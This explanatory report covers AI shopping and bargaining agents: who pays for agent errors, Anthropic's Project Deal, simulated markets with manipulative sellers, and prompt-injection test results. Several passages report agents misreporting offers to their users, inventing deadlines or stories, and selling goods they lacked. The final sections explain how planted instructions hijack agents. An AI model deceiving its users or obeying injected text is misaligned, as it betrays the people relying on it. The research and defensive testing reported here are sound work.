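As of late 2026, the user usually bears the loss when an agent misunderstands a request and buys the wrong thing. Target changed its terms in March to cover purchases through an assistant built on Google's Gemini. Target now treats anything bought by an agent the customer has authorised as authorised by the customer, who is responsible for reviewing the agent's activity (Thubron, *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*). The customer can still return the goods under Target's normal policy. Meta's terms also hold users responsible for what Muse does.

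US rules let cardholders challenge unauthorised charges and certain billing errors, but a customer may have to pay if an agent they authorised misunderstood them, KSL reported in October. Banks including Bank of America, Capital One and ING have warned customers to be careful about the permissions they give shopping agents. In TechCentral's *Visa lays groundwork for AI payments in South Africa*, Visa's regional head of risk, Irene Auma, said that existing rules apply and that the consumer remains the originating party even when an agent starts the payment. Visa investigates fraud case by case.

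On the birthday errand, the outcome of a dispute would depend on what went wrong. If a thief took over the user's account and ordered shears, the user could dispute the charge as unauthorised. If the seller never shipped the shears, the user could dispute it as a billing error. But if the agent ordered two pairs by mistake, the bank could say that the user had authorised the agent to buy, and the user would have to rely on the shop's returns policy. OpenAI's wallet preserves the right to dispute a charge, but that doesn't guarantee that the user will win.

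American Express is the exception. In April it announced that it would protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error when they use specified agents, whose identity it verifies at the time of purchase. In November Kiplinger described it as still the only credit card provider to offer such protection. The protection helps when one of these agents makes a wrong purchase on an eligible customer's American Express card. It would presumably not have helped Benning, who paid with store credit, and it does not remedy a disclosed address or a deleted inbox.

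Better records could make some disputes easier to settle. *Get In, Decide, Prove* notes that card networks now have rules for purchases by agents, and that new protocols record what the user authorised. If the record shows a limit of "under $60" and the agent paid $71, the user has evidence that the agent exceeded its authority. The record can't settle a dispute over something the user never stated.

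### Errands that nobody counts

Incidents can show that a safeguard has a gap, but not how often agents fail, because nobody counts the errands that went well. By October Muse had 1.8 million daily users, according to the research firm Sensor Tower. If each of them gave it one errand a day and one errand in 100,000 went badly wrong, there would be 18 serious failures a day, or more than 500 a month. A few alarming news stories are consistent with that rate, but also with much higher or lower ones. The public therefore can't check Meta's description of its cases as isolated.

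The cases that reach the news are also an unusual selection. Robb reviews technology, Mac and Heyneman run startups, and Yue works on AI safety. News reports probably overrepresent strange failures, because a stranger at the door makes a better story than an agent that paid $6 too much for headphones. The user may also never notice the overpayment.

The causes are uncertain too. Most of the accounts come from one side, and an agent's explanation of its own mistake is weak evidence, because a model can write a convincing apology without any reliable record of why it acted as it did. When Mac demanded an explanation, for example, his agent replied, "That's on me." As for the messages that seemed to contain other people's bank balances, Meta said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were real.

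Benning said that her agent works perfectly 90% of the time. That is one person's impression, but it shows how an assistant can be both useful and troublesome.

Surveys suggest relatively few people in the United States let agents buy things. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, found that 8% of US shoppers use agents for purchases, while Global Payments, a commerce software company, put the figure for China at 39%. The National Retail Federation found that 59% of respondents planned to use AI for Black Friday shopping, but only 6% of those who use AI buy with it. Another 45% said nothing would persuade them to trust it with a purchase.

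In a survey of 2,000 US consumers by Visa and the polling company Morning Consult, reported in The Paypers' *Visa B2AI report*, 58% were comfortable with AI comparing prices but only 38% with AI completing a purchase. Sixty percent would not let an agent spend any amount without prior approval. In a survey by Okta, which sells identity software, 31% would let an agent complete a purchase unchecked. Both surveys covered purchases, but in most of the incidents the agent did damage by sending a message, making a booking or deleting something.

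## Agents bargaining for Anthropic employees

News reports cover only failures that somebody notices. If an agent sells a bike for $38 when a stronger agent would have got $65, its user loses $27 but sees only a completed sale. Anthropic measured such losses by running the same market four times with different models.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let agents trade their belongings. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. Their answers went into the agent's instructions. The harness then picked agents at random to act in a Slack channel, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading began, agents acted without the employees' approval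 or input. Anthropic says this isn't how people should deploy agents in the real world.

All four markets ran at the same time with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. People handed over the goods for only one market, an all-Opus one, and they didn't learn which one until they had answered a survey. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

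### The same item in two markets

Anthropic compared the prices that Opus and Haiku agents got for the same item, because comparing average prices could have been misleading. With only 69 people, those who got Opus could easily have owned nicer things by chance, which would have made Opus look like the better seller whatever its skill. For example, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while in another market a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

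Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once with Opus as the seller's agent and once with Haiku, and they sold for $3.64 more on average with Opus. A broader analysis used all 782 sales in the four markets to estimate the effects of the seller's model and the buyer's model separately. The researchers also compared the number of deals each person made with Opus to the number the same person made with Haiku.

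The table shows the main estimates. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per user, Opus against Haiku | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells, Opus against Haiku | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
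| Sale price, Opus seller against Haiku seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid, Opus buyer against Haiku buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| User's satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7), Opus against Haiku | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |
| Price paid by buyers who asked for hard bargaining | $0.56 higher | 0.778 |

The effect on the chance of a sale falls just short of statistical significance, but it is still weak evidence of an advantage.

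The average price differences come to 12% or 13% of the mean price of $20.05. Anthropic compares them with the median price of $12, which makes them look like a fifth of the price or more, but the mean is a better comparison because the differences are also averages. Participants took part in between five and six deals per market on average, so the price gap alone would cost a Haiku user about $15.

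The estimates may somewhat overstate haggling skill, because the deals that took place were not random and Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have found better opportunities. This matters little to the user, who gains either way. However, when a seller gets a higher price, the buyer pays more. The experiment therefore shows what someone gains by having a better agent than other people, but it is much weaker evidence of what happens when everyone upgrades.

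### Hard bargaining and opening prices

One participant wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler", while another told his agent to start with very low offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After accounting for the asking prices, the difference in sale price was about $1 and not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less than other buyers.

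This part of the study is weaker than the comparison of models, because people chose their own bargaining style and may have differed in other ways. Anthropic notes some tension with earlier work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that the way people prompt their agents does affect results.

A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), tested instructions more directly. Agents traded books for employees in six offices, and the researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that there were 201 participants and that half the agents had orders to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure that everyone went home with a book. Ruthlessness raised an agent's score by 0.02 points, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12.

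The opening price may matter more than the tone. In Project Deal, an Opus agent listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent listed the same ruby at $40, and a buyer talked the price down to $35. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) that opening offers heavily influenced the final deals between agents. The agents were good at working out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get a better deal.

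A user might therefore gain more by finding out what an item is worth and setting the opening price than by telling the agent to be tough. Project Deal's results are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because the people who asked for higher prices may have had better things to sell.

### Losses that users did not notice

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Participants also ranked their results in the four markets. Twenty-eight of them had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 11 of these preferred their Haiku result.

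These results don't prove people were equally happy with both models. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be significant. Even if 70% of all users would prefer their Opus results, a test of this size would miss that preference about half the time. Ranking Haiku higher isn't necessarily a mistake, since someone may care more about getting a book they really wanted than about saving $3 on it.

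Still, unlike ordinary users, the participants could see the results from all four markets. Someone who sold the ruby through Haiku in an ordinary market would see only the $35 price, and would consider the sale a success if that was above the minimum they had in mind. They would be even less likely to notice deals that never happened, such as the two that the average Haiku user missed.

A user who sees no sign that something went wrong has no reason to correct the agent. Matt Robb could give Muse a new rule after the failed keyboard pickup because he had found out about the failure. The owner of the ruby would see no such sign, so they would have no reason to change the asking price next time or switch agents, and the developer would receive no complaint.

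Users are unlikely to notice the problem through experience either. Prices vary so much between items that Anthropic needed hundreds of sales to detect a gap of $2.68, and someone who sells half a dozen things a year couldn't distinguish it from luck. A user can check what other shops charge for a standard product such as pruning shears, but a broken folding bike has no list price.

### A second snowboard

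When participants met to exchange their goods, one found that his agent had bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic remarks that the agent had captured his taste uncannily well. But he hadn't said in his short interview that he didn't need another snowboard. People often leave such things out of requests, and the agent had no way to ask him later.

The agent bought the employee a snowboard he didn't need in the real market, where every agent ran on Opus, so the stronger model didn't prevent the purchase. Better bargaining would only have lowered the price.

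In Project Swap, Anthropic measured how well an agent could learn a person's preferences from a short conversation. Participants chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read and separately ranked ten books. The agent's preference between two books matched the person's in 61% of pairs. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but guessing would match 50%. The company concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their users, not because they traded badly.

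Opus's 0.12-point advantage calls for similar caution. Clubic reports that the score came from Claude's ranking of the books, so it measures how well an agent obtained the books Claude predicted its user would want. If those predictions are often wrong, users will benefit from only part of the gain.

### Friendly colleagues and small sums

The participants in Project Deal were volunteers from an AI company, trading with their coworkers. Most items were cheap, and their employer provided the $100. Some people may have cared more about clearing out a closet or joining in the fun than about the price, which could help explain why they were satisfied. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey.

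Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and nobody set out to exploit the other agents. Even so, one agent arranging a free day out with a colleague's dog made up a story about having just moved into a new home. If the stakes were higher, owners would have more reason to encourage their agents to tell useful lies.

Anthropic sells both models and benefits commercially from a finding that the stronger one gets better results. All the agents were versions of Claude, and both models are now a year old. Tests by other researchers with other models are therefore important evidence on whether the gap is real.

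### Unequal agents in other markets

Project Deal's results resemble those of *The Automated but Risky Game*, where weaker agents also lost money to stronger ones. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) also found large differences between models. In it, 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year and negotiated with suppliers. An agent that accepted every opening quote would have scored 0.50 for bargaining. Kimi K2.6 scored 0.596 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.811.

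The choice of model affected results about four times as much as the supplier's bargaining style did. But a model's rank could shift by as many as 13 places depending on the kind of supplier it faced. Almost every completed negotiation with an honest supplier ended in a deal, so the models differed mainly in the price they got. A user who checked only whether the agent had bought the stock would have seen little difference between them.

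Stronger agents can also increase the total value of a deal, not just take a larger share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied bargaining over supply contracts and found that more capable models achieved more of the possible joint gain. They were also less likely to accept contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. Overall, the agents achieved 95.4% of the possible gain but took about three rounds to agree, while an ideal negotiator would have needed 1.25 on average. After losses from delay, the agents achieved only 66.2%, compared with 96.4% for the ideal negotiator.

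Besides general ability, training in bargaining can make an agent a stronger negotiator. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) trained a fairly small model, with 30 billion parameters, to sell to several buyers at once. It captured 70% of the surplus, which is the gap between the lowest price the seller could accept and the highest the buyer would pay. The best general-purpose model captured 19%. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly found that a trained 30-billion-parameter model captured more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4, and that its skill carried over to stronger opponents it hadn't met in training.

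A shopper therefore can't judge how well an assistant bargains from how well it does other work. A large retailer could train a specialist negotiator, while most of its customers would probably rely on general-purpose assistants. The retailer might then get higher prices from them without lying to anyone.

Access to strong models is already unequal. OpenAI offers its personal agents, called dots, only on certain paid plans, Clubic reports, and Meta charges people who use Muse beyond a free allowance. In NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School says that agents could help people who can't afford a professional negotiator, but could also widen inequality if the best ones go mainly to the wealthy. Both could happen at once, because someone who would never have haggled may do better with a weak agent than with none, yet still fall further behind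 people with strong ones.

### Keeping the user in the negotiation

Project Deal excluded users from the bargaining, and some evidence suggests that including them would have helped. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations in seven games, with the same model on both sides. When one agent could consult a simulated user, who also had to approve the final deal, that side's payout rose by an average of 13.7%. A conversation only at the start produced about half that gain, and a user who only sent replies such as "I'll leave it to you" produced none.

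Agents without a user already had the person's full preferences in their instructions, so extra facts about those preferences can't explain the gain. Part of it may come from users encouraging agents to aim higher, since agents with a user made more ambitious opening offers on average. Haiku 4.5 gained 19.0% from having a user, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained 1.7%, which wasn't significant. An attentive user might therefore make up for some of a weak model's disadvantage, but the study didn't test weak models against strong ones.

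Involving the user also created a new problem, as agents misled their own user in 14.3% of games. For example, they misreported the other side's offer, claimed to have sent a counteroffer that they hadn't, or invented a deadline. Misleading the user was not correlated with the payout, so a user could get a good price and still be misinformed about the negotiation.

*AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how an agent can be loyal to its user without disregarding the counterparty's interests. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation. What the user sees during those checks also matters. The users in Pan and colleagues' study couldn't read the messages between the agents. Showing them the counterparty's offers would reveal a misreported price, but not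 whether the agent had failed to seek a better offer.

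## A simulated market with manipulative sellers

An agent can fail to seek a better offer even when hundreds of sellers are competing for the order. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) measures how much customers lose as a result. Its simulated market, built mostly at Microsoft, has 100 agents buying for customers and 300 selling for businesses. The researchers created all the goods and prices, so they know the best purchase available to each customer, which nobody knew in Project Deal.

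### How the market works

The market has two versions, one with Mexican restaurants and one with contractors. In the first, a customer might want a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent starts without information about which restaurants offer all this or what they charge. It searches a catalogue of names and descriptions, then messages some of the restaurants. A restaurant's agent can answer questions and send a proposal that lists items and prices. The customer's agent accepts a proposal by paying.

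The researchers score each purchase in dollars:

U = V × F − P

U is what the customer gains, V is what the whole request is worth to the customer, and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the purchase includes every item and amenity requested, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22, so a customer who pays $9 gains $13 at a suitable restaurant but loses $9 at one without live music. This scoring is harsh, since most people would still get some pleasure from the meal.

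Consumer welfare is the sum of U over all completed purchases. It is highest when every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets the whole request.

### More search results, worse purchases

Under ideal search, each agent received the three businesses that best matched its customer's request. GPT-4.1 and several other leading models then came very close to the best possible outcome. Under realistic search, agents wrote their own queries and received pages of ten businesses matched only on menu items. Welfare fell, but the leading models still did better than either picking a random business with the right menu or picking the cheapest such business without checking amenities.

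Results varied more among smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, whose weights anyone can download, beat GPT-4o under both kinds of search in the restaurant market. Qwen3-14b did badly under both, sometimes stopping before paying and sometimes buying far too much.

The researchers then raised the number of search results from 3 to 100. Microsoft's summary of the study, *Magentic Marketplace*, gives approximate welfare totals for five models. The best possible total was about $2,200, or $22 per customer.

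| Model | Welfare with 3 results | Welfare with 100 results | Share of the best possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | $2,000 | $1,100 | from 91% to 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | $1,850 | $1,700 | from 84% to 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $1,800 | $600 | from 82% to 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $1,700 | $1,350 | from 77% to 61% |
| GPT-4o | $1,550 | $1,450 | from 70% to 66% |

(The summary's text puts GPT-5's final total at $1,400, but its chart and the 44% decline in the paper both point to about $1,100.)

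Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash explored more, going from about 5 messages per customer to more than 110, but its results still got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote to businesses that didn't sell what the customer wanted. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses fill the agent's context and make the first proposals more likely to be poor. Poor first proposals would do little harm if agents waited for better ones, but they rarely did.

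### Taking the first offer

To isolate this habit, the researchers recorded whether agents choosing among three businesses accepted the first, second or third proposal they received. An agent with no preference for early proposals would accept each about a third of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first in 93.3% of cases and the third in 6.7%, a ratio of 14 to 1. The ratio was 13 to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12 to 1 for GPT-OSS-20b, while GPT-4o always accepted the first.

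Bansal and colleagues describe the first proposal's advantage as 10- to 30-fold, but it was smaller in at least one case: among contractors, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. All these percentages are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 choices per model. The models clearly favored the first proposal, but the exact size of the advantage is uncertain because a ratio of 14 to 1 may depend on a single acceptance of the third.

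Suppose three suitable restaurants offer the flautas, and their proposals arrive at prices of $13, $11 and $9, in that order. An agent that accepts the first proposal leaves its customer with a gain of $9 instead of $13, a loss of $4. If the proposals had arrived in random order, the average loss would be $2. The loss rises to $26 if the first restaurant has no live music and the agent pays anyway, because the customer ends up $13 worse off instead of $13 better off.

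The habit also changes sellers' incentives. The restaurant that charges $13 can win the order by replying faster, and the $9 restaurant gains nothing from its lower price if it replies last.

Training can remove a similar habit. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, an untrained selling agent negotiated only with the buyer whose opening offer, $10.50, was slightly above the other two. That buyer would have paid up to $25.40, but one of the buyers the agent ignored would have paid up to $40.11. The trained agent tested all three buyers before settling on one.

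An agent's choice can depend on the order of a list as well as the order of replies. Bansal and colleagues found that leading models chose almost evenly among identical businesses at different positions in the search results. But Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed agents a page of eight products, and all three models they studied favoured the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

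By 2026 the crudest form of this bias was mostly confined to small models. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels and found that five, all small, took the first-listed hotel in 88% to 100% of cases. The other 23 weighed price and quality, though very differently. On the same pairs of hotels, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Neither is necessarily wrong, but if users don't say how much more they would pay for a better hotel, the booking will depend on how the model weighs price against quality.

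### Sellers who lie about themselves

In another set of experiments, Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. The tactics were fake awards and certifications, fake reviews and customer numbers, false warnings about competitors, and basic and strong versions of prompt injection (planted instructions). The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the dishonest business.

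| Model | False awards, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | virtually no effect | virtually no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | little effect | little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | little effect | the strong version worked in part |
| GPT-4o | some effect | often took every payment |
| GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b | awards and popularity claims raised payments | often took every payment |

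Some press coverage gave the impression that every model had failed. Digit.fyi described agents as "falling prey to manipulation tactics" without mentioning the ones that resisted. InfoQ (2025) reported the differences between models, but also quoted TechRadar's verdict that AI tools can't reliably act independently in complex simulations. Microsoft's summary added to the confusion by concluding that agents were susceptible to manipulation, even though its results show that a Claude Sonnet model resisted every attack. A general claim about agents is much more accurate for first-offer bias, which affected every model that could complete purchases.

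The tests probably understate what a determined seller could achieve. The market was static, so sellers could not switch tactics when one failed.

Sellers can also influence an agent without lying. A shop can arrange its pages so that an agent that stops searching early buys the wrong product, or a seller can describe a real advantage attractively. A better search procedure protects against the first tactic, and clear criteria for comparing products help with the second, but neither exposes a lie that the agent cannot check.

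### Shops that profit when agents stop early

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), two of whom had worked on Magentic Marketplace, tested how far a shop can sway an agent's choice using only true information. They built nine simulated shopping sites and gave agents requests for which exactly one product was the best match. Each site had a neutral version and a version that used eight common commercial practices, including sponsored listings, favourable ranking, and prices that leave out part of the cost until later. The products and final prices were the same in both versions, and the agent could find every fact it needed before buying.

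Across five models, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time on the neutral sites and 17.3% on the manipulative ones. When the shop promoted six of its products, agents bought one of them in 62.8% of attempts, compared with 1.3% without the promotion.

Prominent placement drew agents' attention to products and also made them more likely to buy the products they looked at. In one experiment, the researchers moved a single inferior product into a sponsored slot. Agents had looked at it in 45 of 60 attempts when it was in its normal place, but never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they looked at it every time and bought it 48 times.

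Newer models resist manipulation much better. With all eight practices in use and the models set to low reasoning effort, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never bought the best product on the general shopping site. GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%.

That progress disappeared in a larger shop. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol 2,112 products on 88 pages, still at high effort, it found the best one in 90% of attempts on the neutral site. On the other site it failed in all 50 attempts, each time stopping on the first page and buying an acceptable product. The catalogue was too large for the agent to rely on the first products it saw, and the shop chose which products those were.

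The agent also usually favoured the first preference listed when a request gave equal weight to two, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life. Of the products it had inspected, it bought the one that was best on the first preference in 45 of 50 attempts, and in 41 of 50 when the order of the preferences was reversed.

In the large shop, a different harness raised the agent's success rate from 0% to 80%. It had the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and keep them fixed. It also gave the agent a tool for checking, before the purchase, whether the search was complete and whether any missing fact could change the choice. Putting similar advice in the agent's instructions raised the success rate only to 13.3%, although the agent took nearly as much extra time. These results come from only five shopping tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other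 shops.

The harness needs no cooperation from the shop, but it made the agent take 2.6 times as long on the general shopping site. It also needs a capable model. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model, scored only 4.2% on the ordinary tasks with the harness.

### What a sales claim is worth to an agent

A true sales claim can help a buyer, but it is hard to decide how much weight it deserves. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured in money how much weight an agent gives a sentence in a product description. They showed the agent two products with the same price, rating and specifications, and added one sentence to the description of one. They then raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The price increase is the sentence's value to the seller.

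Six kinds of claim each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but their price equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $100 pair of headphones, the weakest claim would let the seller charge $1.60 more before losing half the sales, and the strongest would let the seller charge $21.40 more.

Some of that premium may be reasonable, since a product that 10,000 customers chose may be better. But the agents also paid more for wording that added no information. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" mean the same thing, yet the first earned one of the largest premiums in the study.

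Buecheler and colleagues mostly tested older models such as GPT-4o. In CAVEAT, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of best purchases fell from 100% to 98.3% with only scarcity and popularity claims added, to 96.7% with only badges and prominent ratings, and to 63.3% with only sponsored placement. This suggests that sales language now influences strong agents much less than control of what they see first. The two studies aren't directly comparable, however, because CAVEAT's agents had stated criteria that identified one best product, while Buecheler and colleagues' agents had two nearly identical products and little information besides the claim to help them choose.

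A user can therefore weaken the effect of sales language by telling the agent what matters and how much it is worth, for example "I'd pay up to $5 more for a better-reviewed pair." The agent should not ignore all of the sellers' claims, because some would help it choose.

### False claims that a buyer cannot check

A better buyer may not help if the seller's description is false and the buyer has no other information. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Toolflation*, using tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram. Ten tools competed on each platform, and the researchers first ran every tool to see which of 360 questions it could answer. The buyers, agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw only the tools' descriptions. Selling agents could rewrite those descriptions before each new round. Their only goal was to get buyers to choose their tool more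 often, and their instructions mentioned neither honesty nor exaggeration.

Sellers on all five models tested began to claim things their tools usually couldn't do. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers did about as well as before, partly because longer lists of features helped them pick out the good tools. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, about half the claims had no support in the sample output that the seller had seen. The sellers also copied each other until their descriptions were nearly the same. The buyers' success rate on the Amazon questions fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. Most of the time, the buyers took the first tool on the list.

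The buyers used much newer models than those in Magentic Marketplace, but they had no reviews, brand names or trial runs to consult. A person with the same descriptions would probably have done no better. The result shows what happens when sellers' claims are the only evidence, but buyers in a real shop usually have at least some other evidence.

Changing the sellers' behaviour is possible but unreliable. Adding one sentence that told the Gemini sellers to claim only what their tools return made their exaggeration mild. But the seller writes those instructions and has a reason to leave that sentence out. Tang and colleagues instead suggest that the marketplace display each tool's output next to its description, since it can observe the tools running.

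Agents will also cheat when their users ask them to. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents traded with each other, and varied the instructions given to 20 of them. Under ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals those 20 agreed to as sellers went through even though the item was missing or in worse condition than the seller had stated. When they were told to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly because the agents sold things they had never had.

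In that market, a deal counted as complete once both sides confirmed it, whether or not the buyer received the promised item. A marketplace could make sales without delivery harder by verifying that the seller has the item, or by holding the payment until the buyer has examined it.

Buyers' habits can make fraud easier. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied services where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs, as in car repair. When GPT-5.1 agents played both sides over repeated rounds, sellers got away with widespread fraud because buyers looked mostly at price. Neither side made much use of the option to verify which service the seller had provided. Similarly, a marketplace's published delivery records would help the person buying shears only if the agent checked those records before paying.

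## Hidden instructions in what an agent reads

A dishonest seller can mislead an agent with a false delivery date, or can plant instructions on the page for the agent to follow, such as to send the seller the user's saved address. Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The text can be in a web page, an email, a shared document or a code file, and a person may not notice it. In Magentic Marketplace, the weaker models often made all their payments to whoever had planted the instructions.

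### One stream of text

At each step, the harness gives the model a single text that mixes the user's instructions with whatever the agent has just read. Labels mark where each part came from, and developers train models to prioritize the user's instructions over anything on a web page. But to the model the labels are just more text, and the training produces a strong habit, not a rule that software enforces. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to separate commands from data "instruction boundary collapse".

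Older software had a similar weakness. Websites used to insert visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type a command and the database would run it. Programmers can now prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, because it interprets everything it reads in the same way.

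A strict separation would also stop agents from doing much of what people want. Someone might tell an agent to follow the assembly steps on a manufacturer's page, or to buy everything on a list their sister emailed. The agent has to follow instructions its user didn't write, so it must judge whether each one serves the user's request, and a clever attacker writes instructions that appear to serve it.

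In a direct attack, the person typing to the model tries to override the developer's rules. In an indirect attack, a third party puts instructions in something the agent reads. Someone who sends an agent shopping faces this second danger. Models resist direct attacks better. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones in the company's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation.

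An indirect attack can also reach every agent that opens the page, so the attacker doesn't need to pick a victim. Agents that can both read private data and take actions are the most exposed, because an attacker can make them send the data out. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker could extract data without the user doing anything.

### Attacks on Claude Opus 5

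The most detailed public results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic tested the model on writing code, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing the web.

For coding and computer use, the attacks came from Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that learns from its earlier attempts. It had 200 attempts at each scenario. For browsing, Anthropic used attacks by professional testers, with 10 attempts per scenario.

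Anthropic ran each test with and without extra safeguards. In the coding and computer use tests, the safeguards were "probes", which flag text in a tool's output that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. In the browsing tests, the safeguard was "auto mode", which adds to the probes a second program that blocks dangerous actions. The table gives results for models that reason in writing before they act.

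| Setting | Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios breached | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios breached with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
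| Browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

With no safeguards in place, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded one-thirteenth to one-eighth as often as attacks on its predecessor. General ability doesn't explain the improvement, because 29.7% of the browsing attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, while only 0.93% succeeded against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

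The attacks' success rate varied widely between scenarios. All the successful computer-use attacks on Opus 5 came in one scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked. In browsing, the attacks succeeded about 43% of the time in the 11 scenarios where any of them worked. An attacker who finds one of these vulnerable scenarios is therefore far more likely to succeed than the average implies.

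The zero for browsing with auto mode is impressive, but the true rate could be higher. Successful attacks cluster within scenarios, so the 129 scenarios are a better measure of the sample size than the 1,290 attempts. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the result would be consistent with attackers succeeding in up to about 2.3% of those situations.

Anthropic says it deliberately designed its tests to favour the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know how the victim has set up the agent, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. Claude Cowork, the product used in the browsing test, also always runs with probes. But the coding attacker had trained against earlier models, not Opus 5, and an attacker trained against Opus 5 would probably do better.

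### Results for other models

Anthropic also ran a test that allows comparison between companies, built by Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several developers. The test replays 1,130 varied attacks that people found in a competition and that worked against several models. The attacks don't adapt. They include attempts to steal data and make unauthorised payments.

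A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5, and at least one of 15 attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, with at least one of 15 attacks succeeding 16.5% of the time.

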